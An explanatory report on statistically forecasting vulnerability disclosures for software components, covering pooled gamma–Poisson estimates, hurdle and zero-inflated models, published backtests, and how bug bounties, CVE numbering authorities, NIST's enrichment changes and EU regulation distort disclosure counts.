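In a hypothetical group with a = 0.5 and b = 2 component-years, the average rate is one disclosure per component every four years. The table shows three of the group's components, each observed for 1.5 years.

| Disclosures in 1.5 years | Own rate per year | Pooled rate per year | Next 90 days, unpooled | Next 90 days, pooled |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
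| 0 | 0 | 0.14 | 0% | 3% |
| 1 | 0.67 | 0.43 | 15% | 10% |
| 6 | 4.00 | 1.86 | 63% | 36% |

A component released today has no record, so its forecast is the group's, 6%. A component with 24 disclosures in six years has the same observed rate as the one in the last row, but its pooled forecast is 52% rather than 36% because four times as much evidence supports the high rate.

The forecast for a component with no disclosures falls from 6% at release to 3% after 18 months and about 1% after eight years, although the model assumes that the component's true rate never changes. The forecast falls because the longer a component goes without a disclosure, the more likely it is to be one of the safer members of the group. *Drive Failure and Lifetime Simulation in the Backblaze Drive Statistics Corpus, 2013-2026* (2026) cites Proschan's general proof that a mixture of units with different constant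 rates has a falling hazard. A Weibull shape below 1 in data from many packages may therefore mean only that the packages differ, not that any of them gets safer with age.

The values of a and b usually come from the group's own records, a method called empirical Bayes. If every component has been observed for S years, and their counts have mean m and variance v, then

a = m²/(v − m) and b = aS/m

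A group with S = 1.5, a mean of 0.375 and a variance of 0.656 gives the values in the example. If the variance is no larger than the mean, the counts give no evidence that the components differ, and a single shared rate is enough. When exposure times vary, analysts instead choose the a and b that make the full set of records most probable.

*Hierarchical Empirical-Bayes Forecasting of Sparse Counts with Exposure* (Gudavadze, 2026) tested the method on simulated bookings in 400 airline markets with little traffic, using two weeks of data to forecast the next four. The score was the average negative logarithm of the probability given to each outcome, so lower is better. With an average of 0.15 requests per unit of exposure, pooling scored 0.525, compared with 0.585 for a single shared rate and 0.731 for separate rates. The simulation drew its rates from a gamma distribution, which favours a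 model that assumes that distribution.

A generic gamma distribution, with both parameters set to 0.5 and not fitted to the markets, scored 0.530. Nearly all the improvement over separate rates therefore came from avoiding estimates of zero, rather than from learning how rates were distributed across the markets. The score of 0.731 for separate rates is also somewhat arbitrary, because Gudavadze had to replace each zero rate with a tiny positive number to avoid an infinite penalty.

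Polson, Sokolov and Zantedeschi (2026), in *An Old Look at Empirical Bayes*, object that the method uses the same data twice, first to choose a and b and then to update them, and treats the chosen values as certain. The resulting intervals are too narrow, especially when the group is small. They recommend giving a and b probability distributions of their own. They say the two approaches give nearly identical answers in a large drug-safety database, where the same kind of model covers thousands of combinations of drug and side effect. A dozen serving engines would be a much weaker basis for treating a and b as known.

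### Choosing the comparison group

The forecast for a component with no recorded vulnerabilities depends almost entirely on which components the analyst compares it with. The groups in this table are invented, and all have b = 2.

| Comparison group | Mean rate per year | 90-day forecast, no disclosures in 1.5 years | 90-day forecast, six in 1.5 years |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Mostly obscure packages (a = 0.01) | 0.005 | 0.07% | 34% |
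| The group in the example (a = 0.5) | 0.25 | 3% | 36% |
| Popular network-facing software (a = 2) | 1 | 13% | 42% |

The choice hardly matters for the component with six disclosures, but for the one with none, the highest forecast is nearly 200 times the lowest. If an analyst pooled a new serving engine with everything on PyPI, the engine's forecast would be close to zero, mainly because few people use or examine most of those packages.

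Polson and colleagues require the members of a pool to be exchangeable, meaning that before seeing their records, the analyst has no reason to expect a higher rate from one than from another. *Probabilistic Frequency Hazard Analysis* (2026) applies this idea to electricity supply. Some power sources had no recorded trips (sudden disconnections) in four years, so the study gives each of six technologies its own gamma distribution. The estimate for a wind farm with no trips therefore draws on what is known about wind farms, not on the record of nuclear plants.

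For software, popularity is an obvious candidate predictor. *A Demand-Side Viewpoint to Software Vulnerabilities in WordPress Plugins* (2018) fitted a model to predict which plugins had multiple vulnerabilities, and the number of installations accounted for most of the model's performance. The study covered website plugins, so the effect may be stronger or weaker for AI packages.

Apparent quality is a riskier basis for grouping. *Do Software Security Practices Yield Fewer Vulnerabilities?* (2022) compared the reported vulnerabilities of 2,422 packages with their scores from Scorecard, a tool that rates a project's security practices. Each extra point was associated with about 0.5 more vulnerabilities, contrary to the study's hypothesis. The score explained only about 4% of the variation, so it is a poor predictor in either direction. An analyst who put high-scoring packages in a low-risk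 group would have lowered their forecasts without justification.

Narrower groups contain more similar components but provide less data for estimating a and b. One way to check a group is to calculate how likely its members' records are under the fitted distribution. With a = 0.5 and b = 2, only about one component in 570 should have six or more disclosures in 18 months. If a group of 20 contains such a component, then probably either the component doesn't belong there or the gamma distribution allows too few high rates. The forecast of 36% would then be too low. The drug-safety model that Polson and colleagues describe uses a mixture of two gamma distributions, which can account for a small set of unusually high rates.

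Pooling also improves rankings. *Airport-level runway-incursion rates normalized by movements* (2026) cites work by Goldstein and Spiegelhalter showing that league tables built from small counts mostly reflect sampling error. A component with one disclosure in its first three months has the same observed rate, four a year, as a component with 24 in six years. With the example's values of a and b, pooling lowers these rates to 0.7 and 3.1 a year, respectively.

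### Batches and excess zeros

Counts are over-dispersed when their variance exceeds their mean, which a Poisson distribution does not allow. Some of this over-dispersion comes from differences between components, which the gamma distribution accounts for. The count for a component drawn at random from the group then follows a negative binomial distribution, which has a larger variance than a Poisson distribution with the same mean. *A Large-Scale Security-Oriented Static Analysis of Python Packages in PyPI* (2021) used negative binomial regression for this reason, because the scanner was expected to find nothing in many packages.

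The pooling formula does not account for disclosures that arrive in batches. If the six disclosures in the example came from one audit on one day, they are closer to one event than to six. Counting them as one lowers the 90-day forecast from 36% to 10%. The team would then be forecasting the next batch, which may contain several flaws.

A hurdle model separately models the probability that a period has any events and the number of events in periods that have them. XStream had 29 CVEs from November 2020 to August 2021, an average of 2.9 a month. A Poisson model with that average gives a 6% chance of a month without any, but five of the ten months had none. A hurdle model fitted to the same record gives a 50% chance that a month has at least one CVE and an average of 5.8 CVEs in months that do.

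Croston's method came from inventory planning for goods that sell rarely. It applies exponential smoothing to the non-zero counts and to the gaps between them, then divides the smoothed count by the smoothed gap. For XStream, counts averaging 5.8 and gaps of about two months would give 2.9 a month. The method updates only when an event occurs, so a long period without events does not lower the forecast, and it cannot produce a forecast for a component that has had none.

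*Forecasting IT Security Vulnerabilities* (Yasasin, Prester and colleagues) recommends Croston's method and ARIMA based on monthly counts for browsers, operating systems and office software. Its error measures are a weak guide for sparse records, though. For Microsoft Office 2001, which averaged 0.08 vulnerabilities a month, Croston's method had the lowest mean absolute error of the six methods tested, at 0.28, but forecasting zero every month would have had an error of about 0.08 over the whole record. Gudavadze's simulation shows the same problem. Separate rates had a slightly lower absolute error than pooled ones (0.304 against 0.316), even though the separate rates gave almost no chance to events that then happened.

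In a zero-inflated model, some components never have the event and the rest have rates from a gamma distribution. *Data Mining in Large Frequency Tables With Ontology* (2020) applied this to reports of side effects after vaccination. Let p be the share that never has the event. For a component with no disclosures in S years, the probability that it belongs to this share is

p / (p + (1 − p) × [b/(b + S)]^a)

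If half of all components never have a disclosure and the rest match the example group, a component with none in 1.5 years has a 57% chance of being in the "never" half. This lowers its forecast chance of a disclosure in the next 90 days from 3% to 1.4%. A component with one disclosure can't be in the "never" half, so its forecast stays at 10%. *Advances in Ontology-Based Mining of Adverse Drug Reactions* (2025) derives the corresponding rate estimates, with the same split between zero and non-zero counts.

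This correction was applied to mxparser's forecast, where q was the share of releases that eventually have a severe CVE. That share is hard to estimate because a gamma distribution with a very small shape parameter also puts most components' rates close to zero, and a few years of records can seldom distinguish "never" from "once in a thousand years". The difference may not matter much for a 90-day forecast.

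Gudavadze points out that many zeros alone do not justify adding a "never" group. The ordinary gamma–Poisson model in the example already predicts that 76% of components will have no disclosure in 18 months, so an analyst should first check whether the actual share is clearly higher, as it sometimes is. Rodriguez et al. (2019), in *Software defect prediction with zero-inflated Poisson models*, found that zero inflation improved the fit to bug counts, with an Akaike criterion of about 607, against 632 for a plain Poisson model and 629 for a negative binomial (lower is better). They used only one dataset, which recorded bugs of all kinds, not only vulnerabilities.

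### Pooling tested on vulnerability sightings

*Modeling Sparse and Bursty Vulnerability Sightings* (Bonhomme and Dulaunoy, 2025) tests several of these models on real vulnerability data. It forecasts sightings, which are dated observations that people are discussing, scanning for or exploiting a vulnerability that is already public. A typical record was 10 to 30 days long and mostly zeros. Seasonal ARIMA sometimes forecast negative counts, with intervals that spanned several orders of magnitude. Poisson regression and simple decay curves looked more sensible, but the paper compared the models by eye.

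*Borrowing Strength Across Vulnerabilities* (Bonhomme and Dulaunoy, 2026) replaced this with a scored backtest. It used daily counts for 24 vulnerabilities from a public service run by Luxembourg's incident response centre. Most were high-profile flaws such as Log4Shell, and their histories ran from 11 days to nearly four years. The models forecast the count for each of the next seven days, then moved forward a day and forecast again.

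The first experiment fitted each vulnerability separately. The five with enough history provided 2,296 forecasts per model. The table lists the CRPS, which measures the error of the whole forecast distribution, and the calibration error. Lower is better for both.

| Model | CRPS | Calibration error |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Average of the last 7 days | 0.274 | 0.146 |
| Hurdle, negative binomial | 0.308 | 0.071 |
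| Hurdle, Poisson | 0.321 | 0.105 |
| Last value repeated | 0.321 | 0.172 |
| Negative binomial, constant rate | 0.377 | 0.230 |
| Poisson with a time trend | 0.426 | 0.180 |
| Croston's method, corrected for bias | 0.564 | 0.258 |
| Poisson, constant rate | 0.579 | 0.282 |
| Negative binomial with a time trend | 4.532 | 0.286 |

The seven-day average had the lowest CRPS, while the negative binomial hurdle model was the best calibrated. The thousands of forecasts rest on only five vulnerabilities, so small differences between models may be due to chance.

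Bonhomme and Dulaunoy conclude that fitting a time trend is harmful. The negative binomial model with a trend failed badly because it extended the slope of a burst exponentially. However, the Poisson model did better with a trend than without one. The results are therefore evidence against extrapolating trends from short records without a limit, but they are less clear about trends in general.

Croston's method did poorly here but well in the study by Yasasin and colleagues, which used the same kind of bias correction. The two studies used different scores and data. Sightings tend to surge and then fade, and a method that doesn't update on days without sightings will forecast too many after a surge.

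### Ten days with pooling and thirty without

The second experiment pooled the vulnerabilities. Each one had its own probability of an active day and its own average number of sightings on active days, and the model pulled both towards the values for the other vulnerabilities. For the number of sightings it used a gamma distribution, as above. For the probability it used a beta distribution, which does the same job for quantities between 0 and 1. If k of n days were active, the estimate is

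(k + c)/(n + c + d)

where c and d come from the other vulnerabilities. On average, 21% of days were active. To see how much history each method needs, Bonhomme and Dulaunoy gave every model only the most recent 5 to 30 days.

| Days of history | Hurdle, pooled | Hurdle, unpooled | Moving average |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 5 | 0.221 | 0.293 | 0.320 |
| 10 | 0.187 | 0.266 | 0.298 |
| 30 | 0.148 | 0.198 | 0.202 |

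The pooled model had a lower CRPS with 10 days of data (0.187) than the unpooled model had with 30 (0.198). The same was true in a larger test on the 200 most-sighted vulnerabilities, where the scores were 0.101 and 0.116. In that test, pooling reduced the CRPS by 24% with 5 days of data and by 16% with 30, as the theory predicts. In the smaller test, the reduction was about 25% in both cases, so scarce data may not be the only reason pooling helped there.

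The backtest gives pooling an advantage because, when forecasting each vulnerability, the model learned from the full histories of all the others, including sightings after the forecast date. The advantage is probably small, since the model takes only a few averages and measures of spread from those histories.

More elaborate models did not help. When Bonhomme and Dulaunoy gave the group's parameters their own probability distributions, as Polson and colleagues recommend, the CRPS with 14 days of history worsened from 0.166 to 0.197. The simpler model's 80% intervals already contained about 96% of outcomes, partly because most outcomes were zero, and the added uncertainty made the intervals even wider. This does not contradict Polson and colleagues' warning about intervals that are too narrow, because these were already too wide. A zero-inflated model with pooling scored 0.208, which was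 better than the unpooled hurdle model's 0.233 but worse than the pooled hurdle model's score.

Pooling also reduced the CRPS by roughly a quarter for forecasts of exploitation reports alone. Forecasting each type of sighting separately and adding the results gave a slightly less accurate total than forecasting all sightings together. Counts of published exploit code and exploitation reports tended to rise on the same days, and the code did not reliably appear first. However, the dates of exploitation reports often reflect when a catalogue added an entry.

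These experiments measured attention to known vulnerabilities, so they support pooling for disclosures only by analogy. Every vulnerability tested already had sightings, and the larger set contained the most-sighted ones, whereas most components have no recorded disclosures. The seven-day average did well in these tests but is unlikely to do so for disclosures, because a component's recent average is nearly always zero. Pooling should matter even more when records are this sparse, but the forecasts would then depend heavily on the comparison group, and the experiments did not test how to choose one. There seems to be no comparable backtest of pooled disclosure forecasts for individual packages.

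## How rewards, reporting rules and cataloguing shape the data

The pooled estimates above treat every component-year alike, whether researchers spent the year combing through the code or never opened it. But a flaw alone does not produce a disclosure. Someone has to find it, report it and get a record published. The average number of disclosures a year is therefore a product:

disclosure rate = N × f × r × c

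N is the average number of undisclosed flaws in such a component, f is the chance that someone finds a given flaw within the year, r is the chance that the finder reports it, and c is the chance that the report leads to a public record. The table uses invented values.

| | Component A | Component B |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Flaws present (N) | 20 | 200 |
| Chance that someone finds a given flaw in a year (f) | 50% | 10% |
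| Chance that the finder reports it (r) | 80% | 50% |
| Chance that the report leads to a public record (c) | 75% | 60% |
| Disclosures a year | 6 | 6 |

Component B has ten times as many flaws as component A, but the two cannot be distinguished using disclosure data, however much is collected. If the number of flaws follows a Poisson distribution with mean N, and each flaw gets through the steps independently, the number of disclosures is also Poisson, with mean N × f × r × c. This product is the same for both components, so any given record is equally likely for either. Ten more years of records would give a better estimate of the six disclosures a year but leave N unknown. The difference would matter if someone searched harder, because an audit that found and published every flaw would produce about 20 disclosures in A and about 200 in B.

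Separating the factors requires evidence from outside the catalogue. Leverett and colleagues mention the Lincoln index, which estimates N from the overlap between the flaws two teams find in the same code. If each team finds 10 of A's 20 flaws, about five will be on both lists, so the estimate is 10 × 10 / 5 = 20. If each finds 20 of B's 200, only about two will be on both, so the estimate is 20 × 20 / 2 = 200. The teams have to work independently, and the flaws the first team finds must stay unfixed until the second has finished. Public catalogues can't supply the overlap, because a flaw should get only one identifier however many people find it.

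### Huntr's bounties for AI packages

A bug bounty pays outsiders for each valid flaw they report, which gives them a reason to search for flaws and to report them. Huntr, a bounty programme that covered open-source AI software until June 2026, was also a CVE Numbering Authority (CNA), so it could raise three of the four factors (searching, reporting and cataloguing) at once.

Huntr opened in 2020 as a bug bounty programme for open-source software in general. According to Protect AI, a security company, it grew into the world's fifth-largest CVE Numbering Authority (CNA). Protect AI bought Huntr in 2023 and restricted it to AI and machine learning. Huntr's *Select your report type* listed top payments of $1,500 for a flaw in an open-source repository and $3,000 for one in a model file format.

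Huntr's *Participation Guidelines* describe how huntr handled vulnerability reports. Huntr kept each report private at first and invited the package's maintainer to judge it. If the maintainer confirmed the flaw, the researcher got a bounty and the flaw got a CVE identifier where one applied. If the maintainer did not respond, huntr's staff aimed to decide within 45 days. Huntr also paid maintainers for fixes. By default, it published the report 90 days after submission, though maintainers could ask for longer.

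Ayala and Garcia (2025), in *Towards Understanding Bug Bounties for AI/ML Open-Source Vulnerabilities in GitHub Repositories*, collected 6,427 huntr reports, some from before the change of scope. Reviews of the AI reports took 85.7 days on average, and about four in five took between one and three months. If researchers searched for vulnerabilities more intensively in January, the increase would therefore tend to appear in the records around April.

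Huntr's rules also affected which flaws got a record. Its staff would usually mark a report as informational if a library merely let its user load a pickle file, which can contain instructions, but would accept the same weakness in a server that let remote users upload such files. Huntr excluded flaws in live websites and demonstrations on copies of the software hosted by third parties. Its *New top bounty* warned that the programme could not yet confirm CVE assignments or disclosure dates for model file formats, so the highest payments could go to findings that never reached the catalogue.

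The change of scope in 2023 is visible in the records. According to *What is the @huntrdev CNA?*, a page on the tracking site RadicalNotion.AI, huntr's original CNA has published 1,582 CVEs since 2021, most often for the text editor Vim, but none in the last two years. *What is the @huntr_ai CNA?*, from the same site, counts 758 from its AI successor since 2023, most often for Lunary, a tool for monitoring language-model applications, and two chat interfaces, lollms-webui and AnythingLLM. Vim's total did not necessarily fall, because its maintainers could still get identifiers from another CNA, but a model fitted only to huntr's records would wrongly show Vim's vulnerabilities ending in 2023.

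*Demystifying LLM Supply Chain Vulnerabilities in the Wild* (Wang, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) covers 529 vulnerabilities in 77 open-source projects for building language-model systems. Of these, 348 (66%) came from huntr. Wang and colleagues apparently kept huntr's copy when a flaw appeared in several sources, so some of the 348 might have become public without huntr.

In Wang and colleagues' data, logging and operations tools averaged 11.3 vulnerabilities per project and user-facing applications averaged 10, compared with 2.3 for model-serving software. They attribute the high counts to exposure to users. That is plausible, but Lunary is counted among the logging and operations tools and the two chat interfaces among the user-facing applications, so part of the gap may come from where bounty hunters chose to look. They can run a chat interface on a laptop, while testing a serving engine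 may require an expensive graphics processor. A forecaster who used the averages to choose comparison groups would be mixing differences in search effort with differences in the number of flaws.

Ayala and Garcia found that 44.4% of the AI vulnerabilities with CVE identifiers were missing from the NVD. They partly blame NIST's processing problems in 2024. Some of the identifiers may also have been reserved but unpublished.

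### Bounties and floods of AI-written reports

A bounty also gives people a reason to submit reports they haven't checked, and language models have made such reports easy to write. According to LWN, Daniel Stenberg, lead developer of the widely used data-transfer program curl, added a form that asked reporters to declare any use of AI, which worked for three or four reports before people stopped admitting it. He also banned offenders, but they could open new accounts. Shaming them publicly helped a little. Curl ended its bounty in January 2026.

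Curl kept receiving vulnerability reports after its bounty payments ended. According to Claw Times (2026), which cites Stenberg and Mashable, it received more reports in 2025 than in the previous two years combined and was on course in April to double that figure in 2026. The share that its developers confirmed as vulnerabilities had recovered to about 15–16%. A forecaster who expected the end of payments to reduce curl's disclosures would probably have been wrong. This doesn't show that the bounty had no effect, because AI tools improved at the same time.

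The Internet Bug Bounty, which several large software companies fund, also stopped taking submissions in March 2026. It had awarded more than $1.5 million since 2012, 80% of it for new findings and 20% for repairs. In Slashdot's *Internet Bug Bounty Pauses Payouts, Citing 'Expanding Discovery' From AI-Assisted Research*, the bounty company HackerOne says that AI had upset the balance between findings and the capacity to fix them. Node.js, a system for running JavaScript on servers, paused its bounty after losing funding. GitHub kept its own but requires reporters to verify AI-assisted findings and include a working demonstration.

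The Apache Software Foundation stopped accepting reports from huntr. Its security team writes in *huntr.com discontinued* that the volume of reports had "exploded" and their quality had "imploded", perhaps because other bounties had closed or because AI tools had spread. If the closures were the cause, ending one bounty can increase the number of reports about packages that another still covers.

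Huntr stopped taking reports about open-source software on 30 June 2026, partly to spare maintainers the work of judging them. It now runs competitions in which people attack AI agents in environments it controls, though its model-file programme was still open at the time of the change. Huntr promised to keep private any report it had not fully processed by 31 July, so some flaws that people had already reported may never get a public record.

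The huntr closure is an unusually clear case of a change that a forecaster could have known about in advance. Suppose a package had 12 disclosures a year, eight of them through huntr. If nobody reports those flaws elsewhere, the rate falls to four. If everyone who reported through huntr moves to GitHub's free reporting channel, which huntr recommended to maintainers, the rate stays at 12. Past records can't narrow this range, but they do show which packages the closure affects, since it changes little for a package with no huntr reports.

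### GitHub and VulnCheck in early 2026

Far larger changes came from the CNAs, two of which, GitHub and the security company VulnCheck, accounted for most of the spring excess. Gamblin found that GitHub published 4,313 CVEs from January to April 2026, up from 785 in the same months of 2025. VulnCheck's count rose from 26 to 837.

Gamblin attributes GitHub's growth to a larger curation team and to backfill, which means assigning CVE identifiers to old advisories that had only a GitHub identifier. Backfill raises c in the product above for flaws that were already public. Gamblin reasonably concludes that the underlying rate of software defects had not jumped, but he does not give the share of new entries that were backfill.

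GitHub's figures suggest that new reports were a large part of the rise. In 2025, its CVE count grew by 10 to 16% a quarter, reaching 883 in the last quarter, according to GitHub's *A year of open source vulnerability trends*. Had growth continued at 16% a quarter, January to April 2026 would have brought about 1,400 CVEs, a third of the actual number. The number of people reporting vulnerabilities and the number of repositories they targeted had both more than doubled, according to GitHub's Madison Ficorilli, quoted in Cyber Daily's *AI revolution?* (2026). Reports across GitHub quadrupled in the first quarter of 2026 compared with the previous 90 days, and no single reporter accounted for more than about 3% of them.

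If CVEs had quadrupled along with reports, there would have been about 4,700 in four months without any backfill, more than the actual 4,313. This estimate is crude because many reports are invalid and valid ones take time to become CVEs, but it shows that a large backfill is not needed to explain the rise.

In GitHub's *Inside the Advisory Database and what happens when vulnerability volume breaks records* (2026), Ficorilli writes that GitHub received almost 4,000 requests for vulnerability identifiers in May, nearly ten times as many as a year earlier. GitHub granted between 91% and 94% of requests throughout the surge, so their quality did not noticeably fall. Cornelißen reports that by November, Josh Bressers of VulnCheck was attributing most of the year's growth to people using AI to search for vulnerabilities.

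Comparing the date of each GitHub advisory with the date of its CVE record would measure the backfill directly. For example, an advisory from 2023 that got its CVE identifier in March 2026 is backfill. No one seems to have published such a count.

VulnCheck's growth is easier to interpret as cataloguing, because it assigns identifiers to flaws that no other CNA has claimed, including some that were already known. Empirical Security found that VulnCheck had been publishing at an increasing rate since it started, and attributed this to growing capacity rather than a sudden surge in AI findings.

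Backfill can also make disclosures appear to fall as it runs out. GitHub's curators have been adding a separate backlog of old vulnerabilities to its advisory database, and they had nearly finished by 2025.

| GitHub advisories reviewed | Newly reported | Backfill | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2023 | 3,065 | 1,792 | 4,857 |
| 2024 | 3,142 | 2,093 | 5,235 |
| 2025 | 3,734 | 367 | 4,101 |

The total fell by 22% from 2024 to 2025, while newly reported vulnerabilities rose by 19%. A model fitted to the totals would have wrongly shown a downward trend just before the largest increase on record.

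Gamblin's finding that the new volume added little urgent work is based on a forecast. He projected that 47 of GitHub's entries from May to December would be actionable, or 0.6% of its expected total, along with 22 of VulnCheck's 3,027 (0.7%).

Shares this low were normal before the jump. In GitHub's 2025 figures, only 18 of about 4,100 reviewed advisories, or 0.4%, were in CISA's catalogue of exploited vulnerabilities. That test is stricter than Gamblin's, which also counted entries with high EPSS scores, so the two shares aren't directly comparable. But a share below 1% isn't evidence that the new entries matter less than the old ones.

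### Silent fixes and late records

When a maintainer fixes a flaw in an ordinary release without mentioning it, the flaw may never enter the component's vulnerability record. A project that announces every fix can therefore look more dangerous than one that announces none. Hasan and colleagues found that 43% of the Java fixes they studied were silent, but every flaw in their sample eventually reached the NVD, so their figure doesn't measure how many silently fixed flaws never get a record.

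Help Net Security's *In GitHub's advisory pipeline, some advisories move faster than others* reports how long GitHub took to review advisories after a patch was released. For advisories published after mid-2022, the median was two days if the advisory came from a repository on GitHub and 28 days if it came through the NVD. GitHub's curators typically reviewed the NVD entries less than a day after receiving them, so most of the 28 days must have passed before the entries reached them.

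These delays grew in 2026. Private reports on GitHub rose from about 550 a week in January to more than 3,000 a week for most of May. From mid-April, GitHub often missed its own targets, and processing times grew to a week, then to several weeks for a meaningful share of advisories. In May it published a record 1,560 reviewed advisories, more than five times its usual monthly output, but was still falling behind. The May count therefore depends on how many advisories the curators could review as well as how many flaws were reported.

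Jericho (2026) points out that neither MITRE nor the NVD tracks when a vulnerability was first disclosed, so the number of CVEs published in 2025 is not the number of vulnerabilities disclosed that year. A forecaster who wants the date of first disclosure has to look for it in advisories, bug reports and mailing lists.

### NIST's priorities and the Cyber Resilience Act

On 15 April 2026, NIST stopped trying to enrich every CVE entry in the NVD. Submissions had risen 263% between 2020 and 2025. NIST's staff enriched nearly 42,000 entries in 2025, 45% more than in any earlier year, but still had a backlog dating from early 2024. They now prioritize entries that meet set criteria, such as those for critical software, and label the rest "Lowest Priority". They also moved backlogged entries from before March 2026 to "Not Scheduled". Anyone can email NIST to request attention for a particular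 entry.

The entries still exist, so a simple count of CVEs is unaffected. But many datasets select entries by the product names that NIST adds. If a library has ten CVEs a year and NIST now enriches only three of them, its rate in such a dataset falls by 70% even though the library hasn't changed. Obscure packages are less likely to meet the criteria, so the missing entries are not a random sample. GitHub's curators match advisories to packages themselves, so their database is a better source for most AI libraries.

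Until April 2026, NIST added its own severity score to every entry. It no longer does so routinely when the CNA has supplied one. CNAs such as suppliers and bounty programmes may score flaws differently from NIST, so a count of "high-severity" flaws that spans the change may mix two standards.

As adopted in 2024, the EU's Cyber Resilience Act (Regulation 2024/2847) requires manufacturers that sell software or connected devices in the EU to report actively exploited vulnerabilities in their products from 11 September 2026. They must send an early warning within 24 hours of learning of the exploitation, a fuller notification within 72 hours, and a final report within 14 days of a fix or other remedy becoming available. Manufacturers have similar duties for severe security incidents. The reports go to a national response team and ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, not to the public, so they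 don't automatically add to the CVE catalogue.

Most of the Act's other requirements apply from 11 December 2027 and could affect disclosure counts more. Manufacturers will have to publish information about the vulnerabilities they fix once an update is available, though they may delay this in justified cases. They will also have to report flaws they find in a component, including an open-source one, to its maintainers. Both rules should reduce silent fixes and raise the disclosure rate of ordinary libraries. The effect on AI components will be uneven because the Act places much lighter obligations on non-commercial open-source projects and generally doesn't cover hosted services with no accompanying product.

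The CVE Program is also changing its own rules. Its *Frontier AI Researcher CVE Numbering Authorities (CNAs) Pilot* could let leading AI companies act as CNAs for the vulnerabilities they discover. That might speed up cataloguing considerably, and past records don't reflect its effect.

### Corrections and their limits

One remedy is to model each source separately. For the package with 12 disclosures a year, an analyst would fit one rate to the eight huntr reports and another to the remaining four, and could then reduce or remove the first when huntr closed. Separate models also keep a cataloguing campaign at one CNA from raising the forecast for components outside the campaign. Even a single CNA can be too broad to model as one source. GitHub issued 35% more CVEs in 2025 than in 2024, but only 19% more for packages in the ecosystems that its advisory database supports.

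Modelling each source separately leaves each model with fewer events. Flaws also move between sources. MITRE's own CVE assignments fell by 29% in early 2026, which Gamblin attributes to other CNAs handling their own products. Separate models would forecast a decline at one source and growth at another when only the organization assigning the CVEs had changed.

Empirical Security looked for the dates on which individual CNAs sped up. It fitted a segmented Poisson model, in which the monthly count grows at a constant percentage rate that can change at certain dates, and used a statistical criterion to choose the number of changes. For all CNAs together, the fitted model shows an acceleration in October 2022, too early for AI tools to explain it. The method can detect a change only after enough months have passed. Empirical Security warns against using the model for prediction because it assumes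 exponential growth.

Delay needs a different correction, which is to divide the count for a week that ended two weeks ago by G, the share of disclosures that reaches the database within two weeks. If G is normally 90%, four entries give an estimate of 4.4 disclosures. If a surge in disclosures has reduced G to 40%, the same four entries imply ten, and an analyst who used last year's 90% would miss more than half of them. The delay also varies between entries, because GitHub's curators need far longer to work out which package and versions a vague advisory refers to than to check a complete one.

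For a single component, it is better to multiply the exposure time by G than to divide the recent count by G, because that count is usually zero. With G at 40%, a week without records counts as 2.8 days of observation instead of seven, so it lowers the forecast by less.

Search effort can be included in the model as a predictor, most simply by making the disclosure rate proportional to effortᵇ, where b measures how strongly disclosures respond to effort. If a package had four disclosures in a year with 10 active reporters and eight in a year with 40, then b is 0.5, and 160 reporters would produce about 16 disclosures a year. Two years of data are far too few to estimate b reliably, but pooling data across packages could help, and so can comparing disclosure rates before and after a bounty opens or closes.

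Effort is hard to measure. The number of reports is a poor measure when many come from people who haven't read the code. The number of distinct reporters is better, though one person can open several accounts. Companies also rarely publish how much they search their own software. Researchers look where they expect to find flaws, so effort partly reflects N, and adjusting for it may remove some of the difference the analyst wants to measure. A forecast for next year also needs an estimate of next year's effort, which is often as uncertain as the number of disclosures.

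Removing duplicates is more straightforward and can change the rate substantially. Wang and colleagues gathered records from seven sources. After they excluded old and irrelevant ones, 1,399 remained, but these described only 597 distinct vulnerabilities, so counting every record would have more than doubled the rate. The opposite error is to miss records because a product has several names. RadicalNotion.AI lists Lunary as both "lunary" and "lunary-ai/lunary", so a search for one exact name would find only part of its history. Merging records also doesn't settle what counts as one vulnerability. Jericho notes that one person may record a single flaw where another records two.

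A forecaster can also choose an event that depends less on rewards. Counting only severe flaws may not help, because bounties tend to pay more for them and reporters know it. Ayala and Garcia found that 72% of the AI vulnerabilities in their huntr data were high or critical, against about 25% of NVD entries in 2022. AI software may have worse flaws, or bounty hunters may look for severe ones and rate them too high. The two datasets may also use different versions of the severity scale.

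Bounty hunters have less control over whether a vulnerability is exploited. But none of the 758 CVEs from huntr's AI programme is in CISA's catalogue of known exploited vulnerabilities, so there are no cases to fit a model to. By the rule of three, the share that will be listed could still be as high as 0.4%, assuming attackers have had enough time to use the newest CVEs. The catalogue also includes only exploitation that someone noticed and CISA confirmed.

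Counting releases that fix at least one vulnerability is a reasonable compromise. A bounty hunter who reports ten similar flaws may collect ten payments and ten CVEs, but if the maintainer fixes them all in one version, they count as one event. The 29 XStream CVEs from late 2020 to August 2021 would become five events. The count still depends on how often maintainers publish releases and whether they mention security in the release notes, so it corrects for batches of CVEs better than for fixes that maintainers don't announce.

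### Using the counts to plan a response

Many users of these forecasts don't need to know N. A company that has promised its customers to assess every published vulnerability in its product within a week must do so whether the flaw came from a bounty hunter, an AI model or a clerk working through old advisories. Its workload depends on the product N × f × r × c, which is what disclosure records measure. Removing the effect of bounties or cataloguing would therefore make its workload forecast worse.

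Disclosure can also create risk. Greig reports that Google's analysts think attackers may be using AI to study patches and disclosure announcements and build attacks on flaws that are already public. A component with few flaws and many researchers studying it may therefore need urgent updates more often than one with many flaws that nobody has looked for.

A team should count disclosures from the feed whose alerts it investigates. If GitHub assigns a CVE identifier to an advisory from 2023, a team that relies on GitHub's alerts probably dealt with the flaw three years ago, so it should leave this backfill out of its forecast. A team whose scanner reads only CVE entries gets a new alert to investigate and should include the backfill.

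Components A and B would need the same number of people to handle six disclosures a year each, but they would not be equally good choices for a new system. Equal counts do not show that the components are equally safe, so someone choosing between them also needs evidence about the code and how hard people have searched it for vulnerabilities.

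## Whether searching uses up the vulnerabilities

Component B in the previous section had 200 flaws. People reported ten of them in a year, and six of those became public records. If the maintainers fix the ten reported flaws and add no new ones, 190 remain, and the expected number of disclosures falls from 6 to 5.7 the next year. Chance often moves a count of six by two or three, so a few years of records for one component can't reveal such a slow decline. Over a decade, or after a burst of intense searching, the decline could change a forecast considerably. Researchers have disputed since 2004 whether this decline occurs in real software.

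### Operating systems and browsers

In *Is finding security holes a good idea?*, Rescorla took 1,391 vulnerabilities from a 2003 copy of ICAT, the forerunner of the NVD, and estimated when each entered the software. Linear and exponential fits showed no significant fall in disclosures as Windows NT 4.0, Solaris 2.5.1, FreeBSD 4.0 and Red Hat Linux 7.0 aged. When Rescorla grouped flaws by the year they were introduced, from 1997 to 2000, only the 1999 group showed a clear decline in disclosures.

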